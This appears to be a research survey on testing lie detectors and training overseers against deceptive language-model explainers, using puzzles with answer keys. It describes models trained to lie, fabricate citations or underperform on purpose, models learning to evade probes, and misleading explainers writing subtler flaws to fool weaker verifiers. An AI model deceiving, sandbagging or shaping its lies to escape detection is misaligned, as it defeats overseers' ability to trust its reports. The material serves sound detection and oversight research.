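The model learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and continue with spurious reasoning to a wrong conclusion. It then gave the early answer as its own, while the other model followed the text to the wrong conclusion. It also learned to claim that the problem didn't contain enough information and then answer it anyway. This looks like deception because the model was rewarded for misleading a reader and its final answer contradicts its argument. A truncation test would show only that the later text had little effect on the model's answer, which could also happen if the model had been double-checking its work.

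In a deception experiment, the reasoning worth testing is what the explainer writes when it solves the same puzzle under neutral conditions. These tests make little sense on the deceptive explanation, which didn't produce the false answer because the experimenter assigned that answer. If altering a step in the neutral reasoning changes the explainer's answer in the way the puzzle's logic implies, the experimenter has some grounds for treating its written reasoning as evidence of what it believes. If not, the experimenter has to rely on the explainer's repeated answers or look for the belief in its activations.

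## Testing lie detectors on tasks with an answer key

An experimenter who can't trust an explainer's written reasoning might use a lie detector, a tool that scores how likely a model's answer is to be a lie. Puzzles are good for testing lie detectors because the answer key and a belief check together show which explanations the detector should flag.

### Two kinds of detector

Some detectors work from what the model writes. The simplest is a judge, another model that reads the conversation and rates how likely the first model is to be lying. Cooney and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge. They showed it the first model's reasoning and answer, but removed the system prompt to hide any instruction to lie. A judge that sees only a polished puzzle explanation has much less evidence. It could solve the puzzle itself, but that would show only that the answer is wrong, not whether the model was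 lying.

Other text-based detectors question the model. One method asks it 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspect answer and records how strongly it leans toward "yes" on each. A classifier then learns which patterns tend to follow a lie.

Probes look for lies in the model's activations. They require the least extra compute of any detector, because the model computes its activations anyway, and they might catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text, as Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Lies*.

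### Training a linear probe

To train a linear probe on puzzle explanations, an experimenter would take these steps:

1. Collect honest and deceptive explanations of many puzzles and label each one.
2. Run the model on each explanation and save its activations at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all of them. Each explanation becomes a list of numbers, h. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 entries.
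3. Find a list of weights, w, that gives lies a high score and honest explanations a low one, where score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b, and b is a constant.
4. Repeat this for other layers and choose the best one, using puzzles set aside for the purpose.
5. Set a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.
6. Test the probe on new puzzles.

The easiest way to find the weights is to subtract the average activations for honest explanations from the average for lies. Suppose the list had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for lies and (1, 1) for honest explanations. The weights would be (2, 0), so the probe would ignore the second number. With b set to zero, lies would score 6 on average and honest explanations 2. A new explanation with activations (2.5, 4) would score 5, closer to the average for lies. The more common method, logistic regression, adjusts the weights and the constant until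 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) is as close as possible to 1 for lies and 0 for honest explanations.

Setting the threshold to catch more lies also produces more false alarms. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a logistic-regression probe on the middle layer of a small Llama model. It caught about 35% of lies with essentially no false alarms, and 99.8% when allowed to flag a quarter of the honest answers. Small mistakes in setting the threshold can also change the results a lot. Cooney and colleagues found that the code for one well-known probe had set its threshold using scores for single tokens instead of whole answers. Correcting this reduced the share of lies it caught on one dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

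Researchers often report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards. Balanced accuracy, which depends on the threshold, is the average of the share of lies the detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag.

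### Separating lies from falsehoods

The labels in the first step cause most of the problems. If every honest explanation in the training data argues for a true answer and every dishonest one for a false answer, a probe can score perfectly by detecting false answers. It could also learn to detect harder puzzles, if most of the lies are about those, or the wording of the instruction, if only the lying explainer's prompt contains the word "mislead".

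With a puzzle set, the experimenter can cross the two properties:

| | Explainer means to inform | Explainer means to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is true** | Ordinary honest answer | Lie that happens to be true |
| **Answer is false** | Honest mistake | Ordinary lie |

A lie detector should flag both cases in the right-hand column. A falsity detector would flag both cases in the bottom row.

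Honest mistakes come from puzzles that the explainer consistently gets wrong. The same puzzles can supply true lies. If an explainer wrongly believes that A is a knight, it can lie about A only by saying that A is a knave, which is true. Because the explainer finds these puzzles hard, the ordinary lies and honest answers should come from puzzles of similar size whose wrong answers take about as much work to refute.

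*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed how misleading an uncrossed training set can be. In the paper's game, the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each trial assigns new letters to the two values, so no letter is consistently linked to lying.

The bit that the model should report always matches the true bit with allies and is always its opposite with rivals, so a probe trained only on allies could be detecting either bit. Gemma 2 9B had learned through rewards to lie to every rival. A probe trained to read the true bit from its conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, so its predictions were almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on both groups scored 1.000 on the same activations. A researcher with only the first probe might have concluded that the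 model had hidden or lost the true bit.

The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu therefore made another version, in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In one Gemma model, a probe trained on both groups was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests it was reading something the model had computed. Puzzles resemble this version because the prompt contains the clues but not the answer. However, none of the models he tested on the queue version lied reliably.

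Jayabahu's probes recover the true answer rather than flagging lies directly. In a puzzle experiment, researchers could compare the recovered answer with the one the explainer argued for.

#### What existing probes have learned

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used simple arithmetic to test whether eight published probe designs were detecting obedience rather than truth. For example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then supplied either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Seven of the designs tended to rate the wrong answers as more truthful, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The eighth scored 0.96, but its ranking was exactly backwards on another test, about characters who privately believe something false.

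Developers train models to be honest, so a model that lies is usually also disobeying. The researchers suspect that the probes had learned to detect disobedience. They trained their own probe partly on questions where obeying the instructions meant giving a false answer, and it scored 1.000 on the brackets test. They acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to separate truth from obedience.

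Probes can also react to falsehoods that aren't meant to deceive. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on AI misalignment, reports that published probes often flagged sarcasm, "wrong answers only" games and translations of deceptive lines. A puzzle experiment can check for this by having the explainer argue for a wrong answer to a reader who has asked for one.

A lie detector can also use the wording of an answer as a shortcut. Al Zami and colleagues tested detectors on models that denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Llama 3.3 70B gave the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," in 78 lies and 112 honest replies. On these replies, detectors built by contrasting honest and deceptive role-play did no better at the model's middle layer than randomly chosen directions in the activations could.

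They also built a detector from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and wrote the same denials after every question. The detector separated the lies from the identically worded honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. Puzzles allow the same control, because an explainer can state "A is a knight" as a lie about one puzzle and sincerely about another.

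### A classifier for wrong puzzle steps

*A Modular Dataset to Demonstrate LLM Abstraction Capability* (Atanas and Liu, 2025) used generated puzzles to train a classifier on individual reasoning steps. Llama 3.1 8B attempted 10,000 puzzles about where two people are sitting and which colors they are wearing. Each puzzle had one solution and no redundant clues. The prompt contained three worked examples, which encouraged the model to phrase its steps in a standard way so that a program could pick out each claim, such as "Alice is not sitting on the right", and compare it with the solution.

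The classifier, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, used the model's activations at the last five tokens of a claim to predict whether the claim was correct. It was more than 80% accurate on new puzzles at most layers, and most accurate at the middle and later layers. Atanas and Liu made sure that no test puzzle was a training puzzle with the names changed or the clues reordered.

The model solved 67.6% of the puzzles, so most of its steps were probably right, and a classifier that marked every step as correct might also have done fairly well. The labels record only whether a claim agrees with the solution, so a lucky guess counts as correct.

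This classifier detects errors rather than lies. Nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone, so its wrong steps were presumably honest mistakes. This makes the classifier a useful comparison for a lie detector. If a supposed lie detector flags honest mistakes as often as lies, it is probably detecting errors too.

### Quirky models

In an earlier study, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether probes could find the right answer when a model gives a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight small models on each of 12 sets of questions, making 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob.

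In the addition set, the model has to say whether a sum is correct. Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For 35 + 21, Alice accepts 56 and rejects 66, while Bob accepts 66 and rejects 56.

The researchers trained probes to predict the right answer from prompts with Alice, then tested them on prompts with Bob. They measured how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth a probe recovered:

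gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's own answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, its probe was trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. It scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, which recovered about 75% of the gap. On the arithmetic tasks, the share recovered ranged from 49% for subtraction to 88% for multiplication.

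Mallen and colleagues point out that training on Alice's prompts doesn't show whether a probe has learned the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. Training on Jayabahu's allies poses the same problem, but Mallen and colleagues' probes mostly followed the truth. Layer choice seems to explain much of the difference. Their probes on the middle layers tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes also read the true bit correctly in the middle layers and reversed it only in later ones. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on Alice's prompts, a rule that requires no examples of wrong answers.

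They also built an anomaly detector that needed no examples of Bob. It learned the normal pattern of the probes' outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then flagged departures from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. The name in the prompt may have helped, but the detector was probably detecting more than the name, because it did worse on some sets where the models had barely learned Bob's errors.

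These models had learned to answer as Bob would and had no reader to mislead, so they were probably not lying. The study shows that the truth can still be read from a model's activations when its answers are false.

### The "Did you lie?" study

Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors work on models trained to lie about something they demonstrably believe, and whether detectors work better on more capable models. The quirky models leave both questions open.

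#### Verifying the models' beliefs

The researchers trained models to have one of seven hidden behaviors, such as fabricating citations in answers about AI safety or deliberately underperforming on mathematics questions in English. They described each behavior in a system prompt and had a Qwen model answer about 2,000 questions under that prompt. GPT-5.5 made small edits to the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the Qwen model on the edited answers without the system prompt, so that it would show the behavior without being prompted. They did this with two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models and got 13 usable lying models, while a fourteenth did not lie consistently.

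The researchers kept a lie for testing only if the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief. But the models had been trained on such reasoning and might just have been reciting it, so the researchers also gave some of the models new tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it, such as translations that depend on the user's gender.

The models trained to believe that their user was a man or a woman acted on that belief in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. Even a model that fully held the belief wouldn't reach 100%, because some tasks had acceptable answers that didn't depend on it. By comparison, a model that other researchers had trained to think its user was a woman assumed a man 23% of the time. The models that underperformed on mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

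Asking the models about themselves would have been much less reliable. Llama 3.3 70B, which researchers had used for many earlier tests of this kind, claimed to have four of the hidden behaviors on 17.5% to 20% of questions, even though it had not been trained in them.

Verifying beliefs also makes the test circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies they can already detect in some way. Puzzles have the same problem, because a belief check works only if the explainer answers it honestly.

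#### Prompted lies and model size

The study compared four detectors: the judge, the unrelated questions and two linear or near-linear probes. The Apollo probe, an earlier design, is trained on factual statements that follow an instruction either to be honest or to deceive. The new Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations at the "yes" or "no" it gives when asked whether it lied in its last message. The probe's training data include lies that the model then admits and lies that it denies, so "no" can follow either a lie or an honest answer.

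For prompted lies, the researchers used about 5,000 trivia answers from each model, given under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They tested 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The table shows balanced accuracy for seven of the models, ordered by score on a general capability index.

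| Model | Capability | Judge | Unrelated questions | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 9 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 4B | 14 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 27 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
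| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Detector performance correlates with the model's capability, not its size. Three of the four detectors did better on Qwen3.5 4B than on Llama 3.3 70B, which has more than 17 times as many parameters but a lower capability score. The trend is uneven. Kimi K2.6 was the most capable model, but the probes did no better on it than on much weaker ones.

The judge probably improved partly because it had more text to read. It scored at least 0.85 on nearly all the models that write out reasoning before they answer, but was close to chance on Llama 3.3 70B and the older Gemma models, which don't.

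#### Trained lies

Every detector except the judge did much worse on the models trained to lie. The figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

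The Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. Its balanced accuracy was near chance because its threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, didn't suit these conversations.

To find out whether fine-tuning had caused the decline, they gave the system prompts about the user's gender to a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were near chance on these prompted lies as well, so they seem to detect this type of lie poorly whether it is prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline on the trained models.

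The judge scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but it had the advantage of reading the model's reasoning, and the researchers had kept only lies where that reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may still help as one tool among several. Newer probes have done better on some of the same models. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes that read many layers and tokens on a much larger dataset. They tested these probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the eight, but only 0.63 on the one that underperformed on mathematics.

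### How many alarms are real

A detector that does well in an experiment can still raise mostly false alarms in use if lies are rarer there, because experiments usually contain about as many lies as honest answers. A detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.925, near the top of the range for the probes on prompted lies.

Suppose the detector checks 10,000 explanations, of which 1% are lies. It catches 90 of the 100 lies. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest explanations, which is 495 false alarms. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are real.

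| Share of answers that are lies | Lies caught | Honest answers flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 1% | 47% | 1% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 2% |

Reducing false alarms helps a lot, but it usually means catching fewer lies. The row with 47% uses the best result Al Zami and colleagues report for any of their six detectors on any model, with the detector set to flag 1% of honest answers.

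A lie detector can still be useful if only 15% of the explanations it flags are lies. Someone could check the 585 flagged explanations instead of all 10,000 and find 90% of the lies. But it would be unreasonable to treat each flagged explanation as a lie.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which honest answers the experimenter uses to measure it. If a detector partly responds to error, it will flag honest mistakes more often than correct answers. A rate measured only on correct answers would then be too low for settings where the explainer often makes honest mistakes.

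### Training on a detector's verdicts

Training a model to be honest by penalizing the lies a detector catches can teach it either to stop lying or to lie in ways the detector misses. This kind of training is appealing because careful checking by people is expensive. Cundy says in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that examining a single coding transcript in detail for deception could cost thousands of dollars.

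Cundy and Gleave tested which of these happens. In their simulation, careful reviewers, who preferred the truth, checked the answers that a probe flagged, while cheaper reviewers, who preferred the lies, handled the rest. The probe influenced only these preferences and never rewarded the model directly. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

If the detector catches a share s of lies, a lie earns 2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s on average. A lie therefore earns more than the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. This assumes the model can't predict which lies the detector will miss. If the model finds a type of lie that the detector always misses, each lie of that type earns 2, no matter how many other lies the detector catches.

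When training let the model try out many answers of its own, the model sometimes learned to evade the detector, and more than 85% of its answers were deceptive. It became honest instead if the detector caught enough lies or if training kept it close enough to its original behavior. A method that trained the model on a fixed set of answers, leaving it little room to explore, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

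Fewer alarms after such training could therefore mean that the model lies less or that it hides its lies better. On generated puzzles, the experimenter can tell which by counting how often the model argues for wrong answers to puzzles it solved correctly in a belief check before the training. This works because neither the answer key nor the earlier check depends on the detector.

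## Training explainers against a weaker overseer

Researchers can train an explainer against the overseer that reads its explanations, rather than against a lie detector, and train the overseer as well. They call this a prover-verifier game, with the explainer as the prover and the overseer as the verifier. The goal is to produce explanations that a weaker reader can check and an overseer that is hard to fool. The training can also produce an explainer that is good at arguing for wrong answers, which is useful for building deception tests.

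### The original game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the game for yes-or-no questions, with two small neural networks as players. The explainer sends the overseer one message about the question, and the overseer answers. Training tries to reduce two losses:

overseer's loss = −log P(overseer gives the right answer)

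explainer's loss = −log P(overseer answers "yes")

Only the overseer's loss uses the answer key. The explainer is rewarded whenever the overseer answers "yes", so it is trained to help the overseer when the right answer is "yes" and to mislead it when the right answer is "no".

In one task, the overseer had to decide whether a 10×10 image contained a blue plus sign. It could look at only part of the image, so the explainer learned to send it the coordinates of the plus. When there was no blue plus, the explainer sent the coordinates of the patch that looked most like one, and the overseer looked there and rejected the claim.

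An overseer may reach high accuracy during training by recognizing some pattern in its explainer's messages rather than by checking the claims. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the trained overseer and attacked it, first by training the explainer further and then by adjusting the messages directly. On the image task, the overseer still accepted the true claims and rejected nearly all the false ones. An overseer trained with an always-cooperative explainer rejected none of the false claims.

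The order in which the players choose their strategies also matters. If the explainer commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages, since the overseer would use any information to reject false claims. If the overseer sees the question before choosing its rule, it can learn the answer and ignore the explainer. The game works as intended when the overseer commits to a rule first, and the question and the explainer's response come afterwards. An experimenter should therefore test an overseer on new puzzles, against an explainer that has had time to adapt to it.

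### One round with language models

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, ran the first large test with language models, using grade-school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family. They gave half of the training problems to the explainer and half to the overseer, so that the two never trained on the same problem. A round went as follows:

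1. The original explainer and the explainers from earlier rounds write solutions to the overseer's problems. The researchers take equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
2. The overseer learns to give right solutions higher scores than wrong solutions to the same problem.
3. The explainer, a single model with two prompts, writes batches of solutions to its own problems in either a helpful or a misleading role.
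4. The overseer scores these solutions, and the explainer is trained on a reward that combines the score with the answer key.
5. The new solutions join the overseer's training data. Both models then return to their starting state for the next round.

In the second step, the overseer's loss for a pair of solutions is −log σ(V(right) − V(wrong)), where V is the score it gives a solution and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The loss is about 0.31 if the overseer scores the right solution 2 and the wrong one 1, and about 1.31 if it reverses those scores.

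The explainer's reward depends on V′, the solution's score minus the average score of its batch:

| Role | Answer | Reward if V′ is above zero | Reward otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Right | V′ | −1 |
| Helpful | Wrong | −V′ | −1 |
| Misleading | Wrong | V′ | −1 |
| Misleading | Right | −V′ | −1 |

Suppose three solutions in the misleading role score 3, 1 and −1. Their average is 1, so only the first has a positive V′, which is 2. Its reward is 2 if its answer is wrong and −2 if its answer is right. The other two get a reward of −1 whether their answers are right or wrong.

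The answer key labels the overseer's training pairs and confirms that the helpful explainer's answer is right and the misleading explainer's is wrong. The overseer never has access to the key when scoring a solution.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, equal to the overseer's score if the answer suited the role and −2 otherwise. This worked less well, probably because the two roles developed different styles and the overseer could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A very small classifier could still distinguish the roles late in training with this reward, but its accuracy was close to chance by the last round with the reward in the table. This classifier test would be useful in any experiment that trains an overseer on both honest and deceptive explanations.

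This training doesn't establish that the misleading explainer knows the right answer. The explainer was prompted for a subtle flaw as a "study aid", and almost any number is a wrong answer to a word problem, so it could be wrong nearly every time without solving anything. On a two-answer question, such as whether A is a knight or a knave, an explainer can be wrong consistently only if it can tell which answer is right. With more possible answers, the experimenter still needs to check what the explainer believes.

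### Robust overseers and subtler flaws

The method worked when the overseer had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the explainer's training compute. When it had a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive text. An overseer as large as the explainer didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small overseer can't check the solutions at all, and that an explainer can more easily predict the mistakes of an overseer like itself. They couldn't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused these failures.

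To test robustness, they trained new explainers purely to mislead each overseer, in three attacks that each used a different reward. Overseers from later rounds generally took more training to fool. After the initial round, overseers with a hundredth of the explainer's compute withstood all three attacks for the full 8,000 training steps. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fourth round.

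The flaws also became harder to spot. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the misleading explainer correctly worked out that Shawna is 9, but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in this version is right, so a reader has to check the problem to notice that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, not five.

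#### What happened to human readers

Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They collected about 16,000 judgments from 75 people, four of whom they excluded for doing no better than chance. When they trained the explainer only to get right answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained explainer. Solutions from the helpful explainer became easier to judge over the rounds of training. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as the original model's solutions, although the explainer had become much better at mathematics.

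The evidence on misleading solutions is weaker and comes from a pilot study with only ten people. Their accuracy on these solutions fell from round to round, which may mean that explanations that fool a small model also tend to fool people. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue alone could have caused the decline. The paper's abstract reports the result without this caveat.

#### The cost of legibility

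The helpful explainer gained about half as much accuracy as the one trained only for correct answers. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated it, because the explainer had to use the same text to solve the problem and to convince the overseer. They suggest letting one model solve the problem without having to convince the overseer, and training a second to explain the solution.

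Models trained without such a game can also be hard for weaker models to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that gives weaker models progressively longer parts of a stronger model's reasoning and records how often they reach the right answer. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, leading open models did relatively poorly. The test measures how much the reasoning helps a weaker model, not whether the weaker model would notice an error in it.

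### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kim and Lee (2026) tried the two-model approach in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for accuracy and froze it, then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work for a smaller overseer. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 7B, and the overseer was based on Qwen2 1.5B.

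The translator also has two roles. In the "faithful" role it must keep the solver's answer, and in the misleading role it must give a wrong one. "Faithful" means only that the translator's answer matches the solver's. The translator's text is still a rationalization, because it explains an answer that the solver reached.

| Role | Condition on the answer | Reward if the condition holds and V′ is above zero |
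|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Same as the solver's | V′ if the solver is right, −V′ if it is wrong |
| Misleading | Different from the answer key | V′ |

V′ is again the overseer's score relative to the batch, here also divided by the spread of the scores. All other solutions receive −2. The researchers use the answer key to train the solver, label the overseer's examples, set the sign of the faithful translator's reward, and check the misleading translator's answer. They also put the correct answer in the misleading translator's prompt, so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem. Having the answer in its prompt makes it a better source of deceptive explanations than the earlier explainer.

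In the theoretical version of the game, the faithful translator gets more reward for convincing the overseer even when the solver is wrong, which would make it a second misleading explainer on those problems. Here the sign of the reward is reversed, so the translator loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6% |
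| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Version of the earlier method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy had to nearly match the solver's. The comparison with the earlier method is of limited use because Kim and Lee changed several parts of that method and stopped it after four rounds, when the misleading explainer could no longer catch up. Their version achieved just over a quarter of the solver's gain in accuracy, compared with about half in the original study. It also had to write its proof without first working through the problem, which they say may be another main cause of the loss.

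It is also unclear whether the explanations became easier to check. Kim and Lee didn't test them on people, and one of their examples suggests a problem. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator wrote that 42 books were borrowed yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 today, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The misleading translator wrote the same two steps and gave 126. The two explanations differ in substance only in the final number. The faithful one is shorter and tidier than before training, but it no longer shows the addition, so the overseer has to do that step itself to tell which answer is right.

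### Training on single steps

Other versions of the game have the explainer corrupt one step at a time. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) gives the explainer a reward of 1 for a wrong step that fools the overseer, 0 for a wrong step that the overseer catches, and −1 for a step that is still right. Mathematical solutions have no answer key for each step, so a program decides whether a step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. *SPC* (2025) counts a changed step as wrong if a model reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step but never from the changed one. Both methods can mislabel a step. With a generated puzzle, a solver can check each step against the clues.

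*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) makes the explainer the target of persuasion instead of the persuader. The explainer discusses its own solution with a helpful critic and a misleading one, and has to learn which criticism to accept.

An overseer trained in any of these ways may fail on explanations unlike those it has seen. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that an overseer can learn to judge new reasoning from the same source as its training examples and still be unreliable once someone edits proofs in response to its feedback, as a misleading explainer does during training.

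### The limits of a single message

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, identify two theoretical limits of the original game. The first is the range of problems it can handle. The guarantee by Anil and colleagues assumes that some overseer could accept every true claim, given the right message, and never accept a false one. With only one message, such an overseer exists only for problems where every true claim has a short proof that is quick to check. Generated puzzles with a single solution meet this condition, because an honest explainer can show the whole solution. Overseers that can ask questions over several rounds, and tolerate a small chance of error, can in principle check a much larger class of problems.

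The second limit appears when the overseer is allowed to make errors. Hammond and Adam-Day call a protocol valid if its chances of rejecting a true claim and of accepting a false one add up to less than 1. One protocol in their example accepts every true claim and accepts false ones with probability at most 5/8, whatever the explainer sends. It is valid, but it isn't an equilibrium of the game, because the explainer can do better by changing its messages.

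They also argue that the game can settle on an invalid protocol, because the losses are averages and the overseer may sacrifice rare claims to get a common one right. Their example doesn't work as printed, since the explainer would get more acceptances by sending different messages. Still, if only one puzzle in a hundred has a false answer that takes 12 clues to refute, an overseer can accept all of those answers and barely increase its average loss. Hammond and Adam-Day instead propose a game with several rounds of messages and losses that depend on the worst case.

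They tested several protocols on two tasks. In the first, small networks had to determine whether two graphs had the same structure. An overseer that could send queries to the explainer learned to do this almost perfectly. It can pick a random point in one graph and request the matching point in the other. This kind of check is impossible if the explainer sends just one message.

In the second task, GPT-4o mini judged whether a program met its specification after reading GPT-4o's messages. Half the programs contained a bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The protocols with several rounds of questions improved accuracy by about 11% over an overseer trained alone. Some of this gap came from the training method, because the lone overseer became much more accurate when the researchers replaced some of its guesses with the right answer during training.

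*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on the explainer being a program. The overseer can save the explainer's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different one. Unlike a person, the restored explainer doesn't remember the first question. In their construction, after some preparation, the overseer can check a long computation in little more time than it takes to read the input.

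### Reporting an overseer's errors

Reporting an overseer's results takes at least two numbers, the false-acceptance rate and the false-rejection rate (the share of right answers it rejects). Reducing one often increases the other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a reviewer checking the product of two matrices. Under their assumptions about human error, multiplying the matrices in full limits each rate to 6.2%. Five quick random checks take the same effort and limit false acceptances to 3.3%, but false rejections can reach 8.9%.

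An experimenter should measure both rates with the explanation and with only the bare answer, and at each level of refutation cost. Here is how such a report might look, with invented figures:

| Clues needed to refute the false answer | Wrong answers accepted, bare | Wrong answers accepted, explained | Right answers rejected, bare | Right answers rejected, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
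| 3–6 | 25% | 33% | 22% | 12% |
| 7–12 | 48% | 70% | 45% | 20% |

The rows group false answers by how much work it takes to refute them. Right answers can't be refuted, so each one goes in the same row as the false answer to the same question. In this example, explanations lead the overseer to accept more right answers and fewer false ones on the easiest puzzles. On the hardest, they lead it to accept more of both. Its accuracy there, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, rises only from 53.5% to 55%, so accuracy alone doesn't show that false acceptances rose by 22 percentage points.

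Some studies report precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. Precision depends on how many wrong answers the experimenter included.

Running each puzzle several times also helps. An overseer that errs once in a hundred runs on every puzzle has the same average error rate as one that always fails on one puzzle in a hundred, but an explainer that can choose the puzzle would defeat the second overseer every time. To detect such consistent failures, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test problem ten times and counted the problems on which the overseer was wrong in all ten runs.

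### What zero false acceptances can show

Suppose an overseer reads deceptive explanations of 300 wrong answers and rejects them all. Its true false-acceptance rate, p, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no false acceptances in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

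When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Wrong answers tested, none accepted | Approximate bound, 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

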